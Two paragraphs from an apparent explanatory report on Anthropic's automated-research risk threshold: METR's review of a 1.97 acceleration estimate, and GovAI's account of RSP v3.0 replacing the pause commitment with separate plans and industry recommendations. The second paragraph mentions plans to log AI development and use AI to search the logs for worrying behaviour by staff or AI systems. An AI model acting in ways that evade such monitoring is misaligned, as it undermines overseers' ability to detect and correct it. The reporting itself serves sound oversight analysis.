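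The threshold is difficult to apply even to past progress. In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR examined the confidential version of that report and calculated a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Outsiders have even less information for judging the November decision, because some of the forecasts remain confidential.

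Crossing a threshold also commits Anthropic to less than it once did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. At the automated-research threshold, it plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It recommends that every frontier developer go further and make a strong case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe autonomously.
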